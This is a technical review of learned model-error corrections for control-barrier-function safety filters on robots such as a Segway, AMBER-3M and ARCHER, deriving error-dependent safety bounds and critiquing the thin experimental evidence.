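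The researchers described good walking with five conditions, most of them ranges that act as barrier functions. For example, the torso must stay between about 18° of lean in one direction and 3° in the other, and the swinging foot must clear the ground. Training minimises the amount by which the barrier conditions fail, added up over a region of states:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ∫ max{0, −ḣᵢ(z; θ) − α(hᵢ(z; θ))} dz

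Here z stands for the two variables and θ for the network's weights. A loss of exactly zero would prove that the zero dynamics stay safe in that region. The researchers estimated the integral from random samples, and the loss settled at about 0.005. The network therefore did not meet the theorem's condition, although the robot walked stably in simulation.

On the hardware, the robot stumbled forward and could not walk without falling. The researchers collected data over various trials and used a neural differential equation to fit a residual, ε(z), to the error in the zero dynamics. After they retrained the gait network on the corrected model, the robot could walk unaided, but only at a narrow range of speeds. After a second round of data collection and retraining, it could also walk at other speeds.

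Learning the residual in these two variables takes far less data than learning it in the full state, which has ten. As with δ, a residual measured under one gait may be wrong for the next, because the zero dynamics depend on the joint pattern. This may partly explain the second round.

The result is good evidence that a few rounds of real data can fix a controller that fails when first run on the hardware, but weaker evidence about safety. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran or how large the violations were, and their proof that keeping the two variables safe keeps the full robot safe does not cover foot strikes. They also changed the gait and the residual together in each round. A gait network retrained on a model with hand-corrected friction, or with randomly varied parameters, might also have made the robot walk.

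### Learning the margin from simulated futures

Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, moved the data collection into a simulator. Their safety filter treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and a separate controller makes the real machine follow that velocity as well as it can. The difference between the point and the machine plays the part of model error. To allow for it, they add a learned margin to the barrier condition:

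∇h(z)·v ≥ −αh(z) + δ(x)

In this formula, z is the position, v is the velocity command, α is a positive constant, and x is the robot's full state, including its orientation and speeds. The margin δ is never negative and makes the filter stricter, so its sign is opposite to that of the learned residual on the Segway and AMBER-3M.

The projected disturbance describes the error in the barrier rate at the present moment. The margin looks ahead: it is the smallest amount that keeps the whole of the robot's future motion within its barrier condition. The network learns it as follows:

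1. Simulate many robots in parallel under the filter with the current margin.
2. At every state on these runs, find e, the smallest value of ḣ + αh over the next T seconds. A negative e means that the condition will fail.
3. Set the new target for that state to the old margin minus ηe, where η is a step size, and keep it between zero and a fixed cap.
4. Refit the network to the new targets and repeat.

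The loss function in step 4 penalises a margin that is too small more heavily than one that is too large. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the network learns roughly the 90th percentile of the targets at each state. The networks for the Segway and AMBER-3M were trained with a symmetric loss.

The hardware tests used ARCHER, a robot that hops on one foot and steers by spinning three flywheels. It had to cross a cluttered area without touching the obstacles. With no margin, it violated the safety constraint several times. Compton and colleagues then tried two versions of the margin, one calculated on the robot by repeated simulation and one produced by the network. Both kept the robot safe for the whole trial.

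The calculated margin could be updated only about five times a second, too slowly to follow a single hop. The network ran 100 times a second, and its margin rose while the robot was in the air and fell sharply on contact. The margin was larger in the air because a hopping robot cannot change its velocity until it lands. A fixed margin would always have to be large enough for the flight phase.

ARCHER is very sensitive to the position of its centre of mass, which nobody knew exactly, so the researchers varied that position at random in the simulated training runs. This replaces the risky first runs on the real robot, but only for errors that someone thought to vary. The Segway and AMBER-3M procedures need data from the real robot, but they can, in principle, pick up an error that nobody expected.

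Compton and colleagues say that projection-to-state safety ensures only approximate safety, whereas their method formally guarantees it. The guarantee applies to the exact margin, calculated with the robot's true equations of motion over all future time. The robot used a neural network's approximation of that margin, trained on simulated runs of finite length. The evidence from the physical hopping robot is one trial for each filter, with no fixed margin for comparison.

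### How much one run proves

A later experiment from the same laboratory gives an idea of how misleading a single success can be. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, rolled balls at a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and counted how often it avoided them. Their filters contained no learning. The real-time filter, a small optimisation much like the Segway's, allowed for tracking error with a hand-set term that grows with the squared size of the gradient of h. The percentages in their results are all multiples of ten, which fits ten trials for each combination of filter and ball:

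| Balls | Real-time filter alone | Planner alone | Planner and real-time filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1.0 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One, 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Two, 1.0 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Three, 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The real-time filter avoided nine of ten slow balls but only three of ten fast ones. Someone who filmed one run with a slow ball would probably have seen a success and learned nothing about fast balls. Even with a fast ball, they would have had a three in ten chance of filming a success.

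At the usual 95% level, one success in one trial rules out only success rates below 5%, and ten successes in ten trials rule out only rates below 74%. The Segway and AMBER-3M experiments record h continuously, so each run gives more information than a pass or a failure. But neighbouring readings in a run are nearly identical, so thousands of them from one run cannot replace a second run on another day.

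Set against this standard, the experiments with learned corrections look thin:

| Experiment | Test runs shown per filter | Compared with, besides the filter or gait before learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, tilt, simulation | One | Nothing | None on that run |
| Segway, pitch rate, hardware | One | Nothing | None on that run |
| Segway, second study | One | Nothing | Reported as a lower limit on h |
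| AMBER-3M stones, simulation | One crossing | A fixed margin | Up to 0.3 cm |
| AMBER-3M stones, hardware | One crossing | Nothing | Up to 1.9 cm |
| AMBER-3M, Neural Gaits | Not counted | Nothing | No figures |
| ARCHER, hardware | One | Margin calculated on the robot | None on that run |

The order of the runs is a further weakness. On the Segway and AMBER-3M, the uncorrected filter had to come first because its runs supplied the training data. Anything else that changed during the session can therefore be mistaken for an effect of learning. Joint friction may fall as the grease warms up, and a Segway gets weaker as its battery drains. Engineers can easily check for this by rerunning the uncorrected filter after the last learned run. If the old violations return, the improvement came from the network.

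The papers report no hardware test that changed the task between training and testing. Choi and colleagues did better in simulation, where they loaded RABBIT with weights that its network had not been trained on. For the Segway and AMBER-3M, a comparable test would freeze the network and use a new speed profile or a new row of stones.

The most important missing comparison is with a simpler correction. On the simulated robots, the error came entirely from constants such as masses and inertias, which ordinary parameter fitting could have estimated. On the real robots, the engineers could have fitted one constant per barrier function to the labels near the edge of the safe set. For the cart, this would work almost as well as a network, because the residual barely changes near the wall. If a constant had reduced AMBER-3M's violation from 9.2 cm to 3 cm, most of the improvement would have come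 from measuring the barrier rate, and only the last centimetre or so from the network.

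## The guarantee that remains when the error is not bounded in advance

The theorem behind the safety filter covers only commands that satisfy the true barrier condition. A filter with a learned residual enforces a predicted condition, and the size of the prediction error is unknown before the robot runs. Taylor and colleagues noted in their 2019 paper that safety degrades when the estimate is wrong, but they did not say by how much. Their later work quantifies this by showing that the robot stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set S, and that the enlargement grows with the error.

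### Disturbed commands

The idea comes from a problem without learning. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, considered a robot that receives k(x) + d(t) instead of the intended command k(x), where d is an unknown disturbance. They call S input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some size, the robot stays in the set

{ x : h(x) ≥ −G(D) }

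Here D is the largest size that d reaches, and G is an increasing function with G(0) = 0, so without a disturbance the set is S itself. Engineers already added a buffer to allow for disturbances but, according to Kolathaya and Ames, had no method for estimating how large it should be.

A controller can satisfy the barrier condition and still lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. With u = 0 the state shrinks toward zero, so doing nothing is safe. But a constant disturbance of 1, starting from x = 2, drives the state to infinity in about 0.7 seconds, because the factor x² amplifies the disturbance as the state grows. To prevent this, they add ∇h·g, which is −x² here, to the command. The barrier rate becomes x + x⁴ − x²d, which is at least x − d²/4 because x⁴ − x²d + d²/4 is a square. This implies that x never exceeds 2 + D²/4, or 2.25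 for a disturbance of size 1.

### Measuring the disturbance through h

A model error can appear in every equation of motion, so Taylor and colleagues add d to ẋ instead of to the command. If an engineer knows only the size of d, the barrier rate may be wrong by as much as ‖∇h‖·‖d‖, which happens when d points straight at the edge of S. The projected disturbance δ is the actual error in the barrier rate. A robot is projection-to-state safe (PSSf) if it stays in the set above, with D replaced by the largest value of |δ|.

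The difference can be large. For example, the cart on a wide floor approaches the wall 0.3 m/s faster than the model predicts and also slides sideways at 0.5 m/s. The whole error has size 0.58 m/s, which gives an enlargement of 29 cm for α(h) = 2h. Using only δ, which is −0.3 m/s, gives 15 cm. If the cart slid sideways at 5 m/s, the enlargement based on the whole error would be 2.5 m, while the one based on δ would still be 15 cm.

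The formal definition allows a projection onto several numbers, provided it keeps safe and unsafe states apart. The learning method uses h itself as the projection, so S becomes the set of non-negative numbers.

### Deriving the bound

Let δ̃ be the leftover error under the filter now in use. It equals δ − δ̂ if the network predicts δ, and (b − b̂) + (a − â)·k if there are separate estimates. For the uncorrected filter it is δ. Let the decay function be linear, α(h) = γh. The filter keeps the barrier rate that it computes at or above −γh, and the true barrier rate is the computed one plus the leftover error:

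ḣ ≥ −γh + δ̃

Now suppose that δ̃ ≥ −ε at every state, for some constant ε ≥ 0. Then

ḣ ≥ −γh − ε = −γ(h + ε/γ)

Write z = h + ε/γ. Since ε/γ is constant, ż = ḣ, and the inequality becomes ż ≥ −γz. Multiplying by e^(γt) gives

d/dt (z·e^(γt)) = e^(γt)(ż + γz) ≥ 0

The product z·e^(γt) therefore never decreases, and z(t) ≥ z(0)e^(−γt). If z starts at zero or above, it stays there, so

h(t) ≥ −ε/γ at all times

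A robot that starts in S also needs time to get that far out. Since h(0) ≥ 0, the same inequality gives h(t) ≥ −(ε/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)). With ε = 0.3 and γ = 2, a cart that starts at the wall can go at most 2.7 cm past it in the first tenth of a second.

The derivation uses only the lower bound δ̃ ≥ −ε. A negative leftover error means the filter overestimates the barrier rate, and only an overestimate can carry the robot out of S. An underestimate makes the robot more cautious than necessary. The published definitions bound |δ| and so ignore the sign. The cart with the weak motor (ẋ = 0.8u − 0.1) has δ = +0.3 m/s at full speed, so a bound on |δ| allows it to go up to 15 cm past the wall. With only the lower bound, ε is zero and the cart never crosses the wall.

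Two published versions contain sign mistakes. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues print the inequality with −δ, although their definition of δ gives +δ. Taylor and colleagues state that h cannot be falling when h ≤ α⁻¹(δ̄), where δ̄ is the largest |δ|, but the condition should be h ≤ α⁻¹(−δ̄). Under their condition, the cart would stop approaching the wall by the time it is 15 cm away, yet at 10 cm it is still moving at 0.34 m/s. Neither mistake changes the enlarged set for a linear decay function, because both groups bound |δ|.

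For a general decay function the limit is h ≥ α⁻¹(−ε), which depends only on how α behaves below zero, so a designer can tighten the limit by making α steeper there. Suppose the cart has α(h) = 2h in front of the wall and 20h beyond it. It approaches as before and reaches the wall at 10 cm/s, but comes to rest 0.4 cm past it instead of 4.2 cm. With 20h everywhere, the cart would start to slow only 5 cm from the wall and would have to decelerate at about three times the acceleration of gravity. Even when used only beyond the wall, the steeper slope makes the command more sensitive to measurement error there, and a 1 mm error in the measured position now changes the command by 2 cm/s.

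A constant ε is itself a crude description of an error that varies. Keeping δ̃ in the calculation gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γ(t−s)) δ̃(s) ds

so what counts is a weighted sum of recent errors, with a memory of about 1/γ seconds. A leftover error that swings between −0.3 and +0.3 m/s at 50 Hz can lower h by only about 2 mm, although its largest value gives the same 15 cm as a steady error of −0.3.

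A limit on position, as on the walking robot, requires applying the argument twice. If the error in the derivative of hₑ = ḣ + αₑh never falls below −ε, where ε is an acceleration, then hₑ ≥ −ε/γ. Since ḣ = −αₑh + hₑ, the same steps give h ≥ −ε/(γαₑ). The robot must start with both h and hₑ at zero or above. On a walking robot, the guarantee covers a single step, because the state jumps when a foot strikes the ground.

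### Three bounds for the cart

Under the uncorrected filter, the cart's error is δ = −0.2u − 0.1. The error is lowest when the cart moves at full speed, where it reaches −0.3 m/s, so ε = 0.3 and the cart goes at most 0.3/2 m = 15 cm past the wall. It actually comes to rest 4.2 cm past it.

Most of the gap arises because the cart makes its largest error half a metre or more from the wall. An error there makes the cart reach the wall sooner but cannot by itself take it past the wall. To leave S, the robot has to cross its edge, where h = 0, and the derivation can restart at that moment. So ε has to cover only the states at and beyond the edge. The cart's filter commands zero speed at the wall and reverse beyond it, so the lowest error there is −0.1 m/s, and the bound is 5 cm.

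The last 0.8 cm comes from the motor. Beyond the wall the filter commands the cart to reverse, and the overstrong motor makes it reverse harder, so the error shrinks from −0.1 to −0.083 m/s. One can include this effect by solving for the distance c past the wall at which the filter's push back first cancels the error. The filter aims for a barrier rate of 2c there and the error is 0.4c − 0.1, so 2c + 0.4c − 0.1 = 0 and c = 4.2 cm. This answer is exact, but it requires knowing the error as a function of position.

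The same calculation works after learning. For the procedure that refits δ̂ to each new run, with a perfect fit every time:

| Filter | Lowest leftover error on the run (m/s) | Bound | Lowest at and beyond the wall, within the bound (m/s) | Bound | Where the cart rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.3 | 15 cm past | −0.1 | 5 cm past | 4.2 cm past |
| One refit | 0 | At the wall | Above zero | At the wall | 1.0 cm short |
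| Two refits | −0.012 | 0.6 cm past | −0.004 | 0.2 cm past | 0.2 cm past |

### Subtracting a known error

If the engineers do know an ε, they can use it as a fixed margin, like the one on the simulated AMBER-3M, while keeping the learned residual. The filter's condition becomes

∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + δ̂(x) − ε ≥ −γh(x)

The true barrier rate is then at least −γh + ε + δ̃, which is at least −γh because δ̃ ≥ −ε. The ordinary barrier condition therefore holds, and the robot stays in S itself.

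Moving ε to the other side gives −γ(h − ε/γ), so the filter now enforces the condition for a smaller set whose edge lies at h = ε/γ. The enlarged version of that set is S. The robot gives up a strip of permitted states, and the better the model, the more of that strip it gives up unnecessarily. With ε = 0.3, even a cart with a perfect model would stop 15 cm short of the wall. With ε = 0.1, which is enough at the wall, the real cart stops 0.8 cm short.

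The margin also changes the commands, so ε has to bound the error under the filter that already includes the margin. Suppose the motor is weak and the floor slopes toward the wall (ẋ = 0.8u + 0.1). Under the uncorrected filter, the error at the wall is −0.1 m/s. If an engineer subtracts exactly 0.1, the filter commands 0.1 m/s in reverse at the wall. The weak motor delivers only 0.08 m/s against the slope's 0.1 m/s, and the cart comes to rest 1.2 cm past the wall. A margin of 0.125 m/s would have been enough.

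Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, looked for a less conservative margin. They start from a filter whose safety condition includes an extra margin of ‖q‖²/c, where q = ∇h·g is the effect of the command on h and c is a positive constant. For a disturbance of size D in the command, completing the square shows that the guaranteed set is S enlarged by cD²/(4γ). The designer chooses c and does not need to know D to run the filter. A small c keeps the enlarged set close to S but makes the robot more cautious everywhere.

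The test was a detailed simulation of a heavy truck following a vehicle that brakes from 15 m/s to a stop. The controller was based on a much simpler model, with air drag, powertrain behaviour and delays treated as the disturbance. Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but left the safe set, and it still left the set with c = 2.5. With c = 1.5 it stayed inside, but it kept a larger gap even at constant speed, which would probably lead other drivers to cut in.

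Their solution lets c grow with h, so that the margin is large near the edge of the safe set and shrinks further inside. The truck then stayed in the safe set without the long gap. They show this for one recorded braking manoeuvre, so it illustrates the idea more than it measures the benefit. The effect is the same for the cart, which starts to slow 65 cm from the wall and stops 10.8 cm short with a constant margin of 0.3 m/s. With a margin of 0.3e^(−10h), which is also 0.3 at the wall, it starts to slow at 50 cm, as it did without a margin, and stops 5 cm short.

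A margin can also leave the filter without a solution when the motors are weak. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses the case of limited commands.

### The error where there are no data

In their theorem on learned corrections, Taylor and colleagues assume that |δ| stays below a constant at every state in the whole state space. Almost no real robot satisfies this. Even for the cart, the filter commands ever faster reverse as the distance past the wall grows, and |δ| grows with the command. The derivation can do with much less:

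If δ̃ ≥ −ε at every state where h lies between −ε/γ and 0, then h never falls below −ε/γ for a robot that starts in S.

This version is circular, because ε sets the width of the strip and the error inside the strip determines ε. Taylor and colleagues had the corresponding condition in their paper on stability, where the error bound must hold throughout the region to which it confines the robot. In practice, an engineer guesses an ε, checks the error in the resulting strip, and tries a larger ε if the error is too big.

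The check can fail for every ε. Suppose the leftover error is −0.02 m/s at the wall, which is a very good fit, and worsens by s m/s for each metre beyond the wall because the network is extrapolating. The filter pushes back at 2 m/s per metre, so the cart comes to rest 0.02/(2 − s) metres past the wall. This is 2 cm for s = 1 and 20 cm for s = 1.9. For s = 2 or more, the cart never stops. The error outside S must therefore worsen more slowly than the decay function grows, and the training does not ensure this.

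The data are also sparsest in the strip. The robot enters it only when the filter fails, so a better filter leaves less data for learning the error there. The uncorrected cart collects data up to 4.2 cm past the wall, but when δ̂ is refitted after each run, no later run goes more than 0.2 cm past it. Stability is easier in this respect. In the stability paper's simulation of a pendulum whose mass and length were off by up to 30%, the corrected controller kept it close to the desired motion and the training data, where the calculated error bounds were small. Taylor and colleagues point out that a baseline controller may be unable to collect data in the region of interest and that a better controller can steer the system there, but for safety, a better controller steers the robot away from the strip.

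The strip is harder to cover when the system has more states. The Segway's h depends only on its pitch angle and pitch rate, so the strip includes every forward speed at which the Segway might tip too far. A motor usually delivers less torque at high speed, so data from a slow run are of little use for estimating the error in a fast one.

The derivation also assumes that the filter's predicted condition holds throughout the strip, so the motors must be able to execute the commands. The cart that can reverse at only 5 cm/s cannot meet that condition more than 2.5 cm past the wall, and it keeps rolling whatever the value of ε.

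### A bound taken from the run it describes

For the Segway, Taylor and colleagues found the largest error ε on the final run and used it to calculate a lower limit of −ε/γ for h on that same run. Their plots show h staying above this limit, but that follows by calculus when ε is the largest error on the run, whether or not the run was safe.

If the floor is so steep that the cart drifts toward the wall at 3 m/s (ẋ = u + 3), the cart comes to rest 1.5 m past the wall. The largest error on the run is 3 m/s, so the limit is h ≥ −1.5 m, and the plot would again show h within its limit. Only noise in the differentiated signal, or a command that the motor didn't execute, could make the two curves cross.

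A real test of the bound would require estimating ε from earlier runs of the frozen filter and comparing the resulting limit with a new run, preferably on a different task. The guarantee still lacks a way to estimate the worst error from data, which Taylor and colleagues leave to future work.

### Why the training error is not ε

The network's error after training is not a safe substitute for ε, although it is available at once and usually small. The networks on both robots learned by minimising a mean error, and ε is a worst case. Suppose the mean absolute error on the cart's log is 0.01 m/s. Using that as ε would put the cart at most half a centimetre past the wall. But the mean is also about 0.01 m/s if the network is off by 0.007 m/s on 99% of the entries and by 0.3 m/s on the other 1%. If those few entries lie at and beyond the wall, and the network overestimates there, the bound is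 15 cm.

The training data also come from an earlier filter. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues write that with the learned term the enlargement depends on the largest value of |δ − δ̂|. Strictly, δ must be the projected disturbance under the new filter, but the network was fitted to the disturbance under the old one. On the cart with the weak motor and the floor sloping toward the wall, a network can fit the old δ exactly at every state, and the corrected cart still comes to rest 1.0 cm past the wall.

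### What the conditional result is good for

The guarantee is empty if ε is chosen after the outcome is known, because some value of ε fits any outcome, as the steep floor shows. But the original theorem is conditional too. It requires an exact model, which engineers know they don't have. The condition δ̃ ≥ −ε can at least be true, and it is possible to gather evidence for it.

The guarantee also weakens gradually as the error grows. Under the original theorem, an error of a millimetre per second voids the guarantee just as an error of a metre per second does. Here, halving the error halves the enlargement, so an imperfect network is still useful, and a designer can decide whether 1 cm past the boundary is acceptable.

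The guarantee also narrows down what engineers need to measure. They need to know how negative the leftover error gets, but not how positive, at the edge of S and just outside it, under the filter they intend to deploy. For a robot with ten state variables, this is far less work than validating the whole model, although the requirements on where to measure and which filter to use are hard to meet.

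Any bound found later can go directly into the formula. If a statistical method gives 95% confidence that the cart's leftover error stays above −0.02 m/s throughout the 1 cm strip, then with the same confidence the cart stays within 1 cm of the wall. The bound could also come from physics, such as limits on a rider's mass. The same reasoning applies to other learned parts of a controller. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) learns the barrier function itself, as a function of state and command, and defines "error-to-state safety" to describe the effect of the learning error. The method tightens the limits on the state before learning to absorb this error.

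### With no bound at all

Without an ε given in advance, one can still use the measurements from the runs. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues use the drop in AMBER-3M's largest violation as a measure of how much the largest projected disturbance shrank.

The derivation still gives a weaker guarantee, which is that a violation sets a lower limit on the error. If h reaches −V, the leftover error must have been −γV or worse at some moment (or −γαₑV or worse for a position limit, if the step began with h and hₑ at zero or above). The cart's 4.2 cm violation therefore implies an error of at least 0.083 m/s. It gives no upper limit, and even after a run without any violation, the error could be large at a state the robot didn't reach.

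The conditional guarantee also remains, though without a known value for ε. If the leftover error stays above −ε in the strip and the motors can deliver the commands the filter computes, the robot goes no further than ε/γ beyond the edge. An engineer can publish this next to the measured runs. The learned filter may still be less safe than the uncorrected one at states outside the data, where the network can add an error that the nominal model didn't have.

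## Estimating a bound on the error of the network

If the leftover error δ̃ stays above −ε, h stays above −ε/γ. To make this guarantee unconditional, engineers need a value of ε that satisfies the condition. They cannot get this value directly from the trained network, so they have to estimate it, and every method relies on an assumption about states or runs they have not seen.

### The worst error on held-out runs

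The easiest way to estimate the bound is to use a few extra runs. The engineers freeze the filter, run the robot again without adding these runs to the training data, and take the largest overestimate of the barrier rate, which is the largest value of −δ̃. If this is 0.03 m/s on the cart, the limit is 1.5 cm past the wall. The runs have to be new because training has already fitted the network to the old ones, including their noise.

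The estimate assumes that the network's error in later runs will never be larger than in the held-out runs. This assumption can fail if the robot carries a heavier load or crosses a steeper stretch of floor. It can also fail by chance, since the largest error in three runs is usually smaller than the largest in thirty.

Noise has the opposite effect. With 1 mm of noise in h, a label computed over 20 ms has an error of about 0.07 m/s. A ten-second run contains 500 such labels, and the largest of 500 random errors is typically about three standard deviations, or 0.2 m/s. Even a cart with a perfect network would get a limit of 10 cm. Computing the labels over 100 ms reduces this to about 2 cm. It also blurs short errors, but h responds to the error accumulated over about half a second (1/γ), so the blurring has little effect.

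### Extending errors to nearby states

A run covers only the states on its path. To bound the error elsewhere, engineers can assume that it changes gradually. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Near the wall the cart's true residual changes by 0.4 m/s per metre and the network's output by at most 0.5, so the leftover error worsens by at most 0.9 m/s per metre beyond the last state in the log. Suppose that state is at the wall, where the error is −0.02 m/s. Since the filter commands a return speed of 2 m/s per metre past the wall, the cart stops at most 0.02/(2 − 0.9) m, or 1.8 cm, past it.

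Engineers can limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, whose spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU activations never increase the distance between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms. Engineers can rescale the matrices during training to keep this product below a chosen value.

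The weak point of the bound is the Lipschitz constant of the true residual. Data can give only a lower bound on this constant, and noise inflates the estimate. For example, noise alone makes two 20 ms labels taken 1 cm apart differ by about 0.1 m/s, which suggests a constant of 10 per second. The value has to come from physical knowledge, such as how sharply the floor's slope can change. Some errors have no finite constant, such as dry friction in a joint, which reverses sign when the joint changes direction.

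The bound also gets looser as the data get sparser. A grid with ten values for each state variable has 10,000 points for a Segway with four state variables and ten billion for AMBER-3M, a walking robot with ten. At 1,000 readings a second, AMBER-3M would need 116 days to visit each point once.

### Regression for a shifted distribution

A corrected filter takes the robot to states that are rare in the training data. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of states changes but the relation between state and residual stays the same. Taylor and colleagues list it as one reason learning falls short in practice.

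Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) designed a regression for this case in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*. Their motivating example is a drone learning to land fast. The safe data come from slow landings, and each faster landing passes through states that the slower ones missed.

The method chooses the prediction that minimizes the worst-case loss on the planned new trajectory, over all relations between state and residual whose average statistics match the training data. The solution is a Gaussian distribution at each state that depends on r, the density of that state in the training data divided by its density on the new trajectory. The prediction follows the data where r is large and approaches a wide base distribution, chosen in advance, as r goes to zero.

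The predicted variance is at most 1/(2rB + 1/σ₀²), where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the base distribution and B is a lower bound on one of the fitted parameters. With σ₀ = 1 and B = 50, the standard deviation is at most about 0.1 at r = 1 and 0.7 at r = 0.01. An ordinary network, like those used on the Segway and AMBER-3M, does not provide this measure of uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds on the error. The first bounds the average squared error on the new trajectory and is proportional to W, the largest factor by which a state is more common there than in training. It assumes independent samples, although neighbouring readings from one run are nearly identical, and a bound on the average error cannot serve as ε. The second bounds the worst-case error by adding to the error at the training points the distance from them, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the network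 and the true residual. It therefore still depends on the unknown constant. Its proof also assumes that a condition holds at every training point, but training enforces the condition only on average, so one badly fitted state can invalidate the proof.

Because both bounds are hard to evaluate, the algorithm instead uses β times the largest predicted standard deviation on the trajectory, with β = 0.5 for a simulated pendulum and β = 1 for a simulated drone. Even if the true residual had exactly the predicted distribution, at the state where the standard deviation is largest it would lie within this limit only 38% of the time for the pendulum and 68% for the drone.

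The more useful idea for barrier functions is how the algorithm chooses its runs. It keeps a pool of candidate trajectories, discards those whose worst-case path leaves the safe set, runs the most ambitious of the rest, retrains, and repeats. In simulation, the drone learned to land faster while staying within its touchdown limit of 1 m/s, and it landed sooner than with the Gaussian-process models that Liu and colleagues tried. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) adds the command as an input to the same kind of regression. The cart's engineers could do something similar without a new regression by programming the wall 20 cm too close and moving it back 5 cm at a time, so that no run goes more than 5 cm beyond the data.

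### Bounds without a network

If a Lipschitz constant is available anyway, the network may be unnecessary. The method in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* keeps every model error that is consistent with the log and requires safety for all of them. Written for the barrier residual, each log entry with state xᵢ, command uᵢ and label rᵢ restricts the possible values of a and b at a new state x:

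|b(x) + a(x)·uᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ (L_b + L_a‖uᵢ‖)·‖x − xᵢ‖

L_a and L_b are the assumed Lipschitz constants of a and b. The filter enforces the barrier condition for every pair (a, b) that satisfies all these inequalities. The safety margin is thus part of the condition and grows with distance from the data.

Suppose both constants are 0.5 for the cart, and the log has two entries from 10 cm in front of the wall. One has a label of −0.14 m/s at a command of 0.2 m/s, and the other has a label of −0.10 m/s at a command of zero. Given these entries, b at the wall is between −0.15 and −0.05, and b + 0.2a is between −0.20 and −0.08. The worst pair is b = −0.15 and a = 0.35, which means a steeply sloping floor and a weak motor. To be safe in that case, the filter commands the cart to reverse at 23 cm/s, although a reverse command of 8.3 cm/s would hold the real cart still.

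The commands in the log have to differ enough. If the second entry had a command of 0.15 m/s instead of zero, the consistent pairs at the wall would include a = 1 and b = −0.3, which describes a cart that drifts into the wall and doesn't respond to its motor. No command is safe for that cart, so the optimisation has no solution. The paper proves that, if the set of consistent pairs is bounded, a solution exists exactly when the set contains no pair for which the command has no effect and the drift alone breaks the condition.

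The method is hard to apply on a fast robot because each log entry adds variables to the optimisation that the filter solves at every reading. The paper suggests splitting up the data for larger problems. The derivation also leaves out noise, which would add a constant to the right-hand side of each inequality. In the example that side is 0.06 m/s, and noise of up to 0.2 m/s in a label could be much larger. The paper tests the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

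### A bound for the next run

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption about states with one about runs. Suppose the engineers run the frozen filter 19 times, drawing the start position, load and battery charge at random each time, and record the largest overestimate in each run. If they draw a 20th run in the same way, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst. The largest of the 19 values therefore bounds the error of the next run with 95% probability.

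The argument requires only that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so it works for any network and any kind of noise. For N runs, the 95% bound is the value with rank 0.95(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 39 runs this is the second largest. With 18 runs the rank would be 19, so there is no finite bound. A finite 99% bound requires at least 99 runs.

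Because each run contributes its worst error, the bound covers the whole path of the next run. For a single run, the derivation of h ≥ −ε/γ needs only this, so the engineers no longer have to check every state in the strip outside the safe set. If they only want to know how far the cart will go, they can skip ε and record the lowest h of each run, which requires no differentiation. The next run then stays above the lowest of the 19 recorded values with the same 95% probability.

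That figure is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. About one set in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%) happens to contain only small errors and gives a bound that later runs exceed more than 10% of the time. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a stricter rule that also controls this risk, but it needs about 600 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If the engineers take the largest value as the bound, 59 runs are enough for the same guarantee, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%.

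### Adding the margin changes the controller

Engineers usually want ε so they can subtract it in the filter. Once they do, the filter issues different commands, and the next run is no longer exchangeable with the 19 runs that produced ε.

Suppose the largest overestimate in the cart's 19 runs was 0.03 m/s, and the filter uses a learned δ̂. Subtracting 0.03 slows the cart by 0.03 m/s wherever the filter intervenes, which shifts the residual by 0.03 times a. The engineers know only that a lies within ±0.4, so the error could now reach 0.042 m/s. The margin has to cover its own effect:

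ε ≥ 0.03 + 0.4ε, so ε ≥ 0.05

If a could be as large as 1, no margin would be enough.

This calculation requires the cart to pass through the same positions under both filters. A robot with more states takes a different path under each filter, and its errors can change with the path. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* addresses this problem for a car whose driving affects how a pedestrian walks. It bounds the change in the pedestrian's path by a constant times the largest change in the car's commands. The constant depends on the Lipschitz constants of the car's and the pedestrian's motions and on the length of the run. The method must start from a safety radius that is already valid, 2 m in its example, which it then reduces over the episodes.

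Engineers can avoid these constants with a second test. They first fix ε and put the margin into the filter, then make 19 new runs. The chance that the error stays within ε in all 19 runs but exceeds it in the next is at most 5%. If the error exceeds ε in any of the 19, they can raise ε and repeat the test, but each attempt adds up to 5 percentage points, so after four attempts the chance of accepting a margin that the next run breaks may be as high as 20%.

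### Coverage at each instant

Many conformal methods for robots treat every reading as a separate data point, because a few runs produce thousands of readings. Their guarantee therefore applies to a single instant, not a whole run. At 100 readings a second, a margin with 99% coverage is too small for about 10 readings in a ten-second run. If the misses were independent, the chance of a run with none would be 0.004%.

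Real misses are not independent, because neighbouring readings have similar errors. The 99% figure is the same whether misses are isolated or consecutive, and whether they happen near the wall or far from it, but the effect on safety differs. If the leftover error exceeds the margin by 0.3 m/s for a single 10 ms interval, h falls by at most 3 mm below the intended limit. Ten such intervals in a row can lower it by 2.7 cm, though the same ten misses do no harm half a metre from the wall.

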